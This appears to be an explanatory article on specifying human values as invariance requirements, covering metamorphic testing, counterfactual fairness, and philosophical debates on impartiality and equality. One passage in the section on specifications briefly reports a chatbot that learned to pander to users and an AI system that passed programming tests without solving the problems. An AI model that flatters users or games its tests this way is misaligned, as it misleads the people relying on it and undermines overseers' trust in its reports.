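# Can human values be specified as invariance requirements on AI behavior?

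## Specifying a value by what should make no difference

An invariance requirement is a rule that a system's behavior must stay the same when its input or situation changes in a stated way. For example, a mortgage lender's software should reach the same decision whatever the applicant's race, and a chatbot should give the same advice about asking for a pay rise whether the user is a man or a woman. Race and sex are protected attributes, meaning characteristics that a decision should not normally depend on. Both requirements express a value that many people hold, and neither describes a good lending decision or good career advice.

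The idea has roots in moral philosophy, software testing and the study of cause and effect, and since 2017 machine learning researchers have given it exact definitions. They have practical reasons, because machine learning models now underpin mortgage underwriting, credit card approvals and small business lending at both global banks and community credit unions (Rajamanickam, 2026, *Decomposing Discrimination*). People also ask chatbots questions they would once have asked a friend or a professional. If some human values amount to a list of things that should make no difference, engineers could test for them and train systems to respect them. How many values fit this form, and how well, is disputed.

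### What a specification is for

A specification states what a system should do, exactly enough that someone can check the system's behavior against it. Engineers distinguish writing a specification from validation, which means checking whether the specified behavior is what users or society need, and from verification, which means checking whether the finished system meets the specification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, applies the same division to AI. Lending software that does exactly what its specification requires passes verification, but it fails validation if the specification is wrong.

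Values stated in everyday language are not specifications. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public document on how its models should behave, calls "Be honest" a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". OpenAI's standard for a substantive rule is that a reader can write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader will recognize as clearly following or breaking the rule. "Treat people fairly" does not meet this standard, because two loan officers could both sincerely accept it and disagree about every application. When a rule is published, outsiders can also tell whether a behavior they dislike is a bug or a deliberate choice, and can argue with the choice.

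Small errors in a specification can have large effects, since training pushes a system toward whatever the developers measured. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that learns to pander to each user's opinions because developers train it to say things users approve of. They also describe an AI system that searched for weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. In both cases, the developers trained for a measurable stand-in (approval, passing tests) and got that instead of what they wanted.

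One response is for developers to specify less, by naming some influences that should not affect the answer rather than trying to define a good answer.

### Fixing the answer, or fixing what must not change it

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a method for testing language software that uses both kinds of rule. The paper applies it to commercial programs that label a text as positive, negative or neutral. Some tests specify the correct label. For example, "I didn't love the food" should be labeled negative. Google's program failed 76.4 percent of the time on sentences of this pattern. Other tests specify only which changes to the text should not affect the label. For example, the tester replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" in a real tweet to an airline and expects the same label as before, whatever that label was. Google's program failed 20.8 percent of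 the tests that switched place names.

The second kind of test doesn't require anyone to label those tweets. If the model's label changes, the tester knows that one of the two labels is wrong, but not which.

Software engineers call the general technique metamorphic testing, and they use it where the correct output is hard to determine. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026) illustrates it with a program that computes sines. The sine of *x* always equals the sine of π − *x*. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.1 can run the program on 1.1 and π − 1.1, and report a bug if the results differ.

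The right output is hard to specify for loan decisions and advice. A rule that specified it for a lender would have to identify the applicants who will repay, but a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. For a user wondering about asking for a pay rise, there may be no single right reply. An invariance requirement avoids both difficulties because it can be tested by changing the applicant's race or the user's sex and comparing the outputs.

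But an invariance requirement is weak on its own, because a system can satisfy it by giving the same output for every input. A program that returned zero for every number would pass the sine test. A lender that turned everyone down would satisfy every invariance requirement, and so would a chatbot with one stock reply. In practice, an invariance requirement therefore works as a constraint alongside another aim, such as predicting repayment or giving useful advice. CheckList combines its invariance tests with tests that specify the answer and tests that specify which direction the output may move. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its label more positive.

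### The requirement in general form

We can treat the system's behavior as a function *f* that maps an input *x* to an output *f*(*x*). For the lender, *x* is a completed application and *f*(*x*) is an approval or a denial, or perhaps an estimated probability of default. For the chatbot, *x* is the entire prompt and *f*(*x*) is a probability distribution over possible replies, because a chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random.

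A test of the metamorphic kind has two parts, which *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) calls an input subrelation and an output subrelation. In an invariance requirement, the relation between inputs picks out pairs (*x*, *x*′) that differ in some way that should not matter. The relation between outputs is sameness:

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′) for every pair (*x*, *x*′) in the chosen set.

When the outputs are distributions, this means that each possible reply has the same probability under both inputs. Two differently worded replies are therefore only weak evidence of a violation, since a chatbot may word its reply differently when the same user asks the same question twice.

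Requiring strict equality is often too demanding. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) studies classifiers that produce a score, and requires only that the two scores differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. For open-ended text, a numerical tolerance is not enough, because someone must first decide what to compare. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares the replies' conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. By that standard, a chatbot may write "she" in one reply and "he" in the other and still treat the two users alike.

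The change can also be to something other than the input. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) defines an invariance requirement over any set of admissible changes to the process that produces the data, such as a shift in the population a system serves or the removal of one person's record from its training data.

Most of the moral content is in the choice of pairs. The lender's critics might pair applications that are identical except for the entry under "race". Or they might pair each applicant with the applicant that person would have been if they had grown up as a member of another race, with whatever schooling and salary would have followed. The second pairing gives a different requirement, often a far more demanding one, and stating it requires causal language.

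### Race, income and a loan

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that describe how each variable depends on the others and on unobserved background factors. A model of lending might have three variables: an applicant's race, the applicant's income and the loan decision. In this example, income depends on race, because some employers discriminate, and on background factors such as talent and luck. The decision depends on income and perhaps directly on race. In a diagram of the model, an arrow runs from race to income, another from income to the decision, and possibly a third directly from race to the decision.

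Income is a mediator in this model, a variable through which one variable affects another. Race's effect through income is indirect, and its effect along the third arrow is direct. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) describes the direct effect as the expected change in approvals if the bank were instructed to treat its Black applicants as white. Models of real lending have more mediators. Rajamanickam's model of mortgage denials includes debt relative to income, loan size relative to property value, and credit score. He separates direct and indirect effects because they call for different remedies. A direct effect should be repaired in the lender's model, whereas an effect through applicants' finances needs a remedy further upstream, such as reforming underwriting guidelines or reinvesting in communities.

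An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and lets the effects follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes it as overriding the normal equation for that variable while leaving the other equations unchanged. Effects then run only forward along the arrows. Intervening on income by giving the applicant a large salary may change the loan decision, but it does not change the applicant's race. Observing income is different, because people who already earn a lot might have a different racial mix from the whole population. An intervention on race changes income, and it changes the decision by both routes.

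A counterfactual concerns a particular case, such as whether an applicant whom the lender turned down would have received the loan had the applicant's race been different. To answer this within the model, an analyst works out which background factors fit what the lender knows about the applicant, holds them fixed, sets race to the other value, and recalculates income and then the decision. The applicant's talent and luck stay the same, but their income may change.

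This is easily confused with an input swap, which changes only the recorded attribute, or the words that express it, and leaves the rest of the input as it was. For example, the entry under "race" changes but the income figure does not. Software that never reads the entry passes every such test automatically. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) discuss this policy as "fairness through unawareness" and find it inadequate, because the remaining inputs can carry much of the same information. In the three-variable model, software that ignores race but uses income still reflects any effect of race on income. With chatbots, testers usually work with pairs of prompts that differ only in how they express one attribute. The user mentions being a woman in one prompt and a man in the other, and asks the same question in both.

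### From a definition of fairness to a training target

In 2017 Kusner and colleagues brought this causal vocabulary to machine learning, defining a decision as fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Garg and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text by swapping words that name groups. They found a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98 percent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 percent. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) extended the requirement beyond protected attributes to anything an analyst thinks should not matter. Its counterfactual invariance requires that the output would have been the same had a given attribute been different. For instance, replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" should not change a program's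 estimate of how pleased the writer is. In 2026 Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, made counterfactual invariance a training target for a language model that writes free-form replies.

### Three disputes

The three-variable model treats race as a variable that an analyst can change, but it is unclear whether anyone can change race and nothing else. Garg and colleagues report an objection from social scientists that if race is a social construction, it may be unreasonable to attempt to modify race and all its associated factors. They argue that the objection doesn't apply to their own experiments, which change words in a comment and not anyone's identity. That reply suits forum comments better than loan applications, where the complaint is about what happened to a person.

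It can be hard to decide which of the attribute's correlates a decision may legitimately rest on. A lender has an obvious reason to look at income. But Kusner and colleagues describe a model in which loan default depends on employment, and employment depends both on the applicant's qualifications and on whether the person hiring was prejudiced. A gap in someone's work history might reflect either. A lender who uses employment may therefore pass on an employer's prejudice, but ignoring it discards information about who will repay. Mathematics can be used to enforce a judgment about which dependences are spurious, but not to make one. Veitch and colleagues leave that judgment to each analyst, for the use at hand.

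Sameness may not always be the right thing to require. "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differ by one word, but Garg and colleagues point out that people on internet forums often use the first as an insult and do not use the second that way. A toxicity classifier that scored the two alike could harm the more vulnerable group. Demir and colleagues allow for such cases by labeling their prompt pairs according to whether the replies should match, should differ, or may do either. They concede that these labels encode contestable claims about when a person's group should change the answer. Comparing replies may also miss some harms. If a remark wrongs people by demeaning them, and it demeans them because of how their group has long stood in relation to others, then giving everyone the same remark might not right that wrong.

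## Impartiality in moral philosophy and the charge that it is empty

Moral philosophers stated values as invariances long before software engineers wrote tests, and impartiality is the clearest example. Bernard Gert defined people as impartial toward a group, in a given respect, if their actions in that respect do not depend on which members of the group gain or lose by them. A teacher who grades impartially would give an essay the same grade if a different pupil had handed it in.

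Impartiality under this definition is not necessarily good. A mugger who robs whoever walks past is impartial among his victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) therefore distinguishes impartiality in general, a formal notion, from moral impartiality, a substantive one whose content philosophers dispute. Much of the dispute is about which changes should not affect a moral judgment.

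### Like cases and exchanged roles

"Treat like cases alike" goes back to Aristotle, who remarks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that quarrels start when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. As an invariance requirement, it means that replacing one case with another like it must not change the treatment. In the *Politics*, Aristotle says that the best flutes should go to the best players, so changing a player's family or looks should not affect who gets them, but changing a player's skill should. He also saw the difficulty that everyone agrees shares should follow merit but people disagree about what merit is. Democrats take it to be free birth, oligarchs wealth or good family, and aristocrats excellence.

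In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick held that if it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it cannot be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are two different people. The verdict on the act must stay the same when they exchange roles, unless a difference in their natures or circumstances gives a reasonable ground for changing it. Sidgwick thought this principle of justice self-evident, but he admitted that it gives incomplete guidance. It does not settle which grounds are reasonable.

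### The creditor who is also a debtor

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare built a method of moral argument on exchanging roles, which relies on a property of moral judgments that he called universalizability. Waldron (1991), in *The Substance of Equality*, explains that a judgment is universalizable if the speaker is prepared to make the same judgment about every relevantly similar case, and has not picked the standard of similarity to suit the conclusion. For example, if the only redhead at a party announces that redheads should always get a double helping of cake, the other guests will suspect that the redhead picked hair color as the standard to get more cake.

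In Hare's main example, A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law lets creditors imprison debtors who do not pay. B wants to imprison A, and asks himself whether he can say that he *ought* to.

Suppose B says yes. Because moral judgments are universalizable, he is committed to the principle that anyone in his position ought to imprison the debtor. C is in that position toward B, so B must accept that C ought to imprison him. Hare also held that moral judgments are prescriptive, meaning that nobody can sincerely accept that something ought to happen without assenting to its happening. B must therefore assent to going to prison. If he can't, he has to withdraw his judgment that he ought to imprison A, though he may still want to.

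The argument does not require C to exist. A creditor with no debts of his own must still ask what he would say about an imagined case in which he owed money. The same requirement applies if B tries to exempt himself. He might claim that only red-haired creditors may imprison people, knowing that he has red hair and C doesn't, but he would then have to stand by that principle in an imagined case where C had red hair and he didn't.

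B can escape the argument by declining to make moral judgments at all, or he can accept the consequence. Hare called people who do the latter fanatics, and his example was a Nazi so devoted to his ideal that he would want to be killed himself if he turned out to have Jewish ancestry. Such a person is consistent, so the argument from universalizability works against B only because B, like most people, does not want to go to prison.

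### Exchanging everyone at once

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has a condition called anonymity that extends the exchange of roles to a whole population. The mathematician Kenneth May stated it for voting in 1952. The result must stay the same however the ballots are reassigned among the voters, so it may depend on how many people voted each way but not on which people did.

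May proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result for every set of ballots, with ties allowed. The result must not depend on who cast which ballot. Swapping the two options on every ballot must swap the result. And if an option ties or wins and a voter then shifts toward it, it must win. The second and third conditions are symmetry requirements. A rule that declared every election a tie would meet the first three conditions, but adding the fourth leaves only simple majority.

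In welfare economics, anonymity applies to people's levels of well-being instead of their ballots. A society in which Ann is at level 10 and Bob at level 2 must rank as equally good as one in which Ann is at 2 and Bob at 10. This requirement permits very different rankings. Adding up the levels and judging each society by its worst-off member are both anonymous methods, but the first ranks a society at (10, 2) above one at (5, 5), because 12 is more than 10, while the second ranks (5, 5) higher.

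Applying anonymity requires a moral judgment about what people exchange. Waldron describes a proposal to count the votes of college graduates double. If a graduate and a non-graduate exchange only their ballots, the result may change, so the proposal violates anonymity. If they also exchange their educational status, the result stays the same. A supporter of the proposal can say that it applies the same educational test to everybody. A critic must then argue that education should not affect the weight of a vote, which does not follow from anonymity.

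### Choosing without knowing who one is

Another way to secure impartiality is to withhold information. If people choose rules for their society without knowing who they will be in it, they can't tilt the rules in their own favor. The choice must stay the same if the chooser's identity changes. Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, describe the general aim of such thought experiments as producing intuitions unaffected by personal characteristics such as age, gender or race.

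In papers published in 1953 and 1955, the economist John Harsanyi imagined a chooser with an equal chance of being each member of society. He argued that a rational chooser would maximize expected well-being, and so would pick the society with the highest average. In the two-person example, the chooser would prefer (10, 2), which gives an even chance of 10 or 2 and so averages 6, to (5, 5), which guarantees 5. Harsanyi's device therefore leads to a form of utilitarianism.

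John Rawls gave the device its usual name, the veil of ignorance, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His choosers do not know their class, their talents or their idea of a good life, and they have no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy. Rawls argued that they would guard against the worst outcome, because they care far more about what they could lose than what they could gain. They would choose equal basic liberties first, and then allow social and economic inequalities only if these benefit the least advantaged and are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity. Rawls measured advantage by goods such as income and opportunity rather than by well-being. If the numbers in the example stand for those goods, his reasoning favors (5, 5).

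In 1975 Harsanyi objected that guarding against the worst leads to absurd choices. Someone in New York with a dull, badly paid job would have to turn down a much better one in Chicago because the flight might crash. Rawls had restricted the rule to choosing the basic institutions of a society, where he thought the stakes and the ignorance were far greater. Both men start from the same invariance but reach different principles because they disagree about probability and risk, which the veil does not settle.

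In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues tested the veil of ignorance in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group whose members started from unequal positions. Those who did not know their own position were more likely than those who did to want the assistant to give priority to the worst-off. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice and were more likely to stand by it once they learned their position. Attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference. The participants reached something like Rawls's conclusion, but apparently not through the reasoning that Rawls or Harsanyi described, since the choosers in both theories think about their own prospects.

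### Westen's argument

All these principles depend on a prior decision about which differences matter. In *The Empty Idea of Equality*, Westen (1982) used this to attack the oldest of them, the principle that likes should be treated alike. He argued that it has lasted for thousands of years because it has no content.

Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, sets out the reasoning before attacking it. If the principle covered only people who are alike in every respect, it would apply to nobody. If it covered people who are alike in any respect, it would require the same treatment for everybody, since any two people have something in common. So it must refer to people who are alike in the respects that matter morally. But one cannot observe that two people are morally alike, as one can observe that they are the same height. To call them morally alike, one must already accept a rule that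 prescribes a certain treatment for people of a certain description. The principle then requires only that people to whom a rule assigns the same treatment receive that treatment.

For example, suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least three times the yearly repayments. Two applicants earn that much. Each qualifies because of her own income, and a loan officer who had never heard of equality would approve both. If the officer turns one of them down, the officer has failed to apply the lending rule to her, and would have made the same mistake if there had been no other applicant.

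The argument assumes that rules settle what is relevant. Moral particularists deny this because they think the same feature can count differently from case to case. But the argument is a strong objection to the way people use the word "equality" in politics. Waldron, reviewing a later book in which Westen expanded the argument, gives the example of a police force with a minimum height that a smaller proportion of women than men meet. Defenders say the requirement treats everyone equally because it is the same for everyone, and critics say it treats women unequally because it excludes a larger share of them. Waldron agrees with Westen that both descriptions hide the real issue, which is whether police officers need to be tall.

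Westen also thought that talk of equality causes confusion and logical errors, and that people would do better to argue directly about which rules are right.

### What the critics rescued

Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient. He argued that equality is still necessary, because without it we could not say that treating people differently matters. Westen can accept that equality is insufficient without giving up much. The claim that it is necessary does challenge his view, but defending that claim requires a case in which the rule for each person, taken separately, misses something.

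Westen presented his thesis as a matter of logic, and *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?*, another reply from the same debate, pointed out that a single counterexample would defeat it. Kent Greenawalt, a legal scholar at Columbia, offered a promising one in 1983. Identical twins with the same background have each committed a burglary and are equally to blame. One has already received probation. The judge who must now sentence his brother believes that prison is the right punishment for both. Greenawalt argued that the judge still has a reason to choose probation, namely that the first twin got it. That reason cannot come from the rule about how to punish burglars, because the judge believes that rule calls for prison.

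Peters (1997), in *Equality Revisited*, agreed with Westen that the traditional principle is a tautology, but distinguished it from a second principle that is not. On this second principle, the fact that one person has received a treatment is itself a reason to give the same treatment to someone in an identical situation. This is a pure invariance requirement, because it compares two outputs without considering whether either is correct. Peters rejected the second principle, and was still debating it with the legal scholar Kenneth Simons in Peters (2000). There are good reasons to doubt it. If the judge gives the second twin probation, the twin is treated the same as his brother but differently from every burglar who received the right sentence. The order of the hearings may also have been accidental, and it seems odd for that to decide whether a man goes to prison. Defenders of the judge's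 leniency could appeal to public confidence in the courts instead, but then the reason for leniency would be the effects of inconsistency, not equality itself.

Comparing the twins also has a more modest use, which is to detect errors. If both deserve the same sentence and only one goes to prison, at least one of the sentences is wrong, just as mismatched labels revealed an error in the place-name tests of Ribeiro and colleagues. Westen's argument concerns someone who already has the complete rule, but people who want to check a decision often have much less. They may be confident that race should not affect a sentence without having a settled view about how long the sentence should be. Their belief about race is a moral premise, as Westen would insist, and it does not follow from the idea of equality. But it assumes less than a full theory of punishment, and it is enough to run the comparison.

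Burton objected that Westen's method, applied consistently, would show that rules are empty too. He imagines a law that makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy. The First Amendment to the United States Constitution protects freedom of speech, but its wording does not settle whether this law is valid. A court has to ask whether hanging an effigy is more like criticizing the governor in a public speech or more like acts the amendment does not protect. Applying the rule therefore takes a judgment about which cases are alike, and Westen had said that such judgments are empty until a rule gives them content. Burton concluded that the method proves too much, and that lawyers should keep both rules and equality. His argument works best against vague rules and has little force against the lender's income rule, which a clerk could apply with a calculator.

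Waldron took a different and arguably more successful approach. He accepted that disputes about equal treatment are usually about which rule to adopt, and asked how to choose the rule. During the Iraqi missile attacks of 1991, Israel issued gas masks to its citizens but not to residents of the occupied territories, saying there were not enough for everyone. Equal treatment doesn't help in this case, because giving everyone the same number of masks would mean giving out none. Waldron compares three rules: giving priority to citizens, to rescue workers, or to the people most vulnerable to an attack.

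Giving masks to rescue workers first can also help people who go without one, since anyone might need rescuing. Giving them to the vulnerable first brings people closer to the same level of protection. In Waldron's illustration, people with a sealed room face a 10 percent chance of harm in an attack and people without one face a 50 percent chance, which a mask would reduce to nearly 10 percent. Giving masks to citizens first appears to offer noncitizens nothing. A requirement of equal concern for everyone under the government's rule therefore counts against putting citizens first, but it does not decide between the other two options.

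Equality enters this argument before any rule is in place, a stage that Westen's argument leaves out. Westen suggested, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that "equal" is redundant in the phrase "equal concern and respect", because saying that every human being has a right to concern and respect would mean the same thing. Waldron grants that the word may be dispensable, but he thinks it is useful because it reminds people that they are denying that some human beings are worth more than others. Equal concern is also a different invariance from equal treatment. If two people exchanged circumstances, their interests would keep the same weight, but a resource such as a mask might go to the other person.

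### Favoring one's own child

Some philosophers have taken equal concern to apply to everything a person does. William Godwin argued in 1793 that someone who could save either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid from a fire should save Fénelon, because his writings would benefit thousands, even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's own mother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people show considerable partiality toward relatives and friends, even though many find abstract principles requiring impartiality plausible. A mother who spends her savings on her own child's education, when other children need the money more, does not seem to be doing anything wrong.

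Bernard Williams gave the best-known version of the objection in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976). He argued that deep attachments to particular people are part of what gives someone a reason to go on living, and that an impartial morality cannot reasonably require people to set them aside whenever an impartial weighing of interests favors doing so.

Defenders of universalizability can reply that it allows parents to favor their own children. The principle "Every parent may favor her own child" names nobody and gives each parent the same permission. Suppose two mothers, each with a child in danger, exchange places completely, so that each has the other's child and the other's history with that child. Each may then favor the child she has after the exchange. If only the children change places and each mother keeps her attachment to her own child, she may still favor that child, because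 being someone's mother is a morally relevant fact. The exchange therefore has to include people's relations to one another as well as their individual traits.

The reply succeeds, but it would also defend an employer who believes that every employer may favor applicants of his own race, since that permission also names nobody and applies to everyone. Hare would ask whether the employer could accept the permission from the position of a rejected applicant, and a sufficiently committed racist might say yes. Something besides universality has to explain why a parent's partiality is acceptable and the employer's is not. Cottingham (1998), in *Impartiality*, describes an Aristotelian tradition that defends partiality by arguing that people need the virtues involved in friendship and self-esteem to develop their distinctively human potential. A tradition stemming from Kant grounds impartiality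 in fairness and equal respect for persons, but tends to leave open how much partiality it permits.

Williams also had a complaint about motives. He imagined a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man saves her because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, Williams said, he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough. On this view, the universal permission can be true and still be the wrong thing to have in mind. A requirement that concerns only behavior cannot capture this criticism, since the man saves his wife whether or not he consults the permission.

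## Counterfactual invariance defined, with a worked example

When philosophers imagine people changing places, they must decide what else about those people changes. In Waldron's example of double votes for graduates, the verdict depended on whether the two voters exchanged only their ballots or their education as well. The general rule in a causal model is that everything the changed attribute affects changes with it, and everything else stays the same. Machine learning researchers have based exact definitions on this rule, although the newest, for language models, departs from it.

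### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues start from a causal model of the people a system makes decisions about. *A* is the protected attribute. *X* is everything else the decision-maker observes about a person. *U* stands for the unobserved background factors, which no observed variable in the model causes. *Y* is the outcome the decision-maker wants to predict, such as whether an applicant will repay, and *Ŷ* (read "Y-hat") is the system's prediction or decision. We can write *Ŷ*(*a*) for the decision a person would receive if an intervention set *A* to the value *a* and the person's background factors stayed as they are. The system is counterfactually fair if, for every person with *X* = *x* and *A* = *a*,

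P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a*′) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every possible decision *y* and every other value *a*′ that the attribute can take. P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given". Both sides are given the same facts, those of the actual person. The left side is the chance of decision *y* as things are, and the right side is the chance of that decision had the attribute been different. The true outcome *Y* appears nowhere, so a rule can satisfy the definition and still predict repayment badly.

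The analyst works out the right side in the same three steps as in the three-variable lending model. Researchers in causal modeling call these steps abduction (inferring *U*), action (setting *A*) and prediction (recalculating the rest). The definition compares probabilities because a record often leaves *U* uncertain.

Systems may also use chance. A lender that tossed a coin for every applicant would satisfy the definition, since each applicant would have an even chance whatever their race. It would fail a stricter version that Kusner and colleagues considered, in which the decision itself must be the same with probability 1, because a second toss might land differently. They preferred the looser version, partly because they thought it unclear whether independent chance of this kind is unfair. The two versions are equivalent for a rule that computes its decision from *X* and *U* without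 chance.

### One applicant, two rules

Let *A* be race, with *A* = 1 for a group that employers discriminate against and *A* = 0 for everyone else. Let *X* be yearly income in thousands of dollars, and suppose that

*X* = 50 − 10*A* + *U*.

Discrimination costs each member of the group 10,000 dollars a year, and *U* covers everything else, such as talent and luck. One applicant has *A* = 1 and *U* = 2, so they earn 50 − 10 + 2 = 42 thousand dollars. The lender sees the applicant's race and income but not *U*.

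Rule 1 approves anyone whose income is at least 45. Rule 2 approves anyone for whom *X* + 10*A* is at least 45, so it adds 10 to the incomes of applicants with *A* = 1 before applying the same cutoff.

An input swap changes the race entry from 1 to 0 and leaves the income at 42. Rule 1 denies the application in both versions, so it passes. Rule 2 fails because it approves the original (42 + 10 = 52) but denies the swapped version (42 + 0 = 42).

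For the counterfactual test, the analyst solves 42 = 50 − 10 + *U* to get *U* = 2. Setting *A* to 0 gives an income of 52. Rule 1 would approve this application but denied the real one, so it fails. Rule 2 compares 52 with the cutoff both times, so it passes.

| | Actual application (*A* = 1, *X* = 42) | Input swap (*A* = 0, *X* = 42) | Counterfactual (*A* = 0, *X* = 52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: *X* ≥ 45 | Deny | Deny | Approve |
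| Rule 2: *X* + 10*A* ≥ 45 | Approve | Deny | Approve |

"Changing only race" can therefore describe two different tests, and each rule passes one and fails the other. If an auditor reports that a lender's software gives the same answer when only the applicant's race changes, the auditor has to say which change they made.

A rule that passes the input swap for every applicant must ignore the race entry. To pass the counterfactual test as well, it must give the same answer at any two incomes that are 10,000 dollars apart. No rule with an income cutoff can do that, but a lender could pass both tests by approving everyone or denying everyone.

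Rule 2 can be criticized for treating two people who both earn 42 differently because of their race. Its defenders can reply that the two also differ in *U*, which is 2 for the applicant with *A* = 1 and −8 for the one with *A* = 0. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, makes a similar argument about a law school applicant whose disability halves their study time. If the disability never improves anyone's grades, an applicant who has it and gets the same grades as a rival who doesn't would have done at least as well as that rival without the disability. A counterfactually fair score that rises with both actual and counterfactual grades will therefore rank the applicant at least as high as the rival.

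A harder problem is that the borrower must repay the loan out of 42,000 dollars, not 52,000. Silva, a co-author of *Counterfactual Fairness*, accepts that such risks are real and asks whether approval does the applicant a favor. He answers that people with a higher chance of failing are not predestined to fail, and that institutions could take on more of the cost of failure, such as through public funds or tax incentives for banks. But a lender could accept the definition of fairness without agreeing to bear more of the risk.

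### Estimating the correction

Rule 2 passes the test because its correction of 10 equals the effect of race in the equation for income. Suppose discrimination instead lowered income by 6. An applicant with *A* = 1 and *U* = −7 would earn 37, which Rule 2 would count as 47 and approve. With *A* = 0, the same applicant would earn 43, and Rule 2 would refuse the loan. The same rule now fails the test, so nobody can certify it as counterfactually fair without a causal model.

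Kusner and colleagues give a published counterpart of the two rules. An insurer wants to predict accidents, which aggressive driving causes. Aggressive drivers also tend to prefer red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If *X* measures the preference for red cars and *U* aggressiveness, a simple version of the model is *X* = α*A* + β*U* and *Y* = γ*U*, where the Greek letters are fixed numbers. An insurer that predicts accidents from *X* alone will charge this group too much. But a standard regression on both *X* and *A* gives the prediction

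(γ/β)*X* − (αγ/β)*A* = γ*U*,

in which race has canceled out. The insurer has to use race in the formula to stop race from affecting the price.

The cancellation requires that neither race nor *X* affect the outcome. In another of their examples, a university predicts its students' success after graduation, in a society that discriminates by gender in both schooling and careers. An ordinary regression on academic record and gender will use gender to predict the later discrimination, so its predictions are not counterfactually fair.

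Kusner and colleagues tried their approach on survey data from 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from entrance test scores and college grades, with race and sex as protected attributes. They believed that race and sex affected both inputs, so they could not use either input directly. One of their methods predicted each input from race and sex, then kept only how far the student stood above or below that prediction. Like Rule 2, this removes the average effect of the attributes. Another method estimated an unobserved "knowledge" variable assumed to influence all the grades and scores.

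Both methods reduced accuracy. The typical error was 0.918 for the remainder method and 0.929 for the knowledge variable, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. But these errors measure the distance from actual first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues thought were biased.

When recorded outcomes are biased, a predictor that is less accurate on them may be more accurate on the true outcomes. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, tested this by adding an artificial protected attribute to a real income data set and then introducing errors into one group's recorded outcomes. On the distorted data, a counterfactually fair predictor was 77.0 percent accurate, compared with 82.8 percent for an unconstrained one. On the undistorted data, the fair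 predictor was more accurate, at 82.0 percent compared with 80.3. The researchers knew exactly how the data was distorted because they had introduced the errors, but a real lender rarely has that knowledge.

### Irrelevant attributes in general, and chatbots

The broader requirement of Veitch and colleagues covers any irrelevant attribute *Z*, such as the genre of a film when a program estimates a reviewer's star rating from the review. Let *X* now be the whole input, and let *X*(*z*) be the input that we would have seen if *Z* had been *z* and all else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance then requires a predictor *f* to give every such version of an input the same output:

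*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′))

whichever two values *z* and *z*′ we compare. The definition permits exceptions so rare that their total probability is zero. If a reviewer's "Adam Sandler" would have been "Hugh Grant" in a review of a romance, the estimated rating should be the same for both texts.

This formula equates two outputs, whereas the one for counterfactual fairness equates two probabilities. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show that the difference disappears when the output is a function of the inputs, because once the inputs are known there is no randomness left in the output to average over.

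Because a chatbot's replies vary by chance, Demir and colleagues return to probabilities. They write *C* for everything in a prompt apart from the demographic information, and *T* for a template that combines *C* with an expression of the attribute. The two prompts to compare are *x* = *T*(*C*, *a*) and *x*′ = *T*(*C*, *a*′). *Y* is now the model's reply, and *H*(*Y*) is its task-relevant behavior, meaning things such as its recommendations and tone, apart from the wording. The requirement is that

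p(*H*(*Y*) = *h* | *x*) ≈ p(*H*(*Y*) = *h* | *x*′)

for every possible behavior *h*, where p is the probability that the model assigns. The sign ≈ means "about equal". Nobody has a general formula for *H*, so the researchers trained their model on a stand-in, the scores that a reward model gives to replies.

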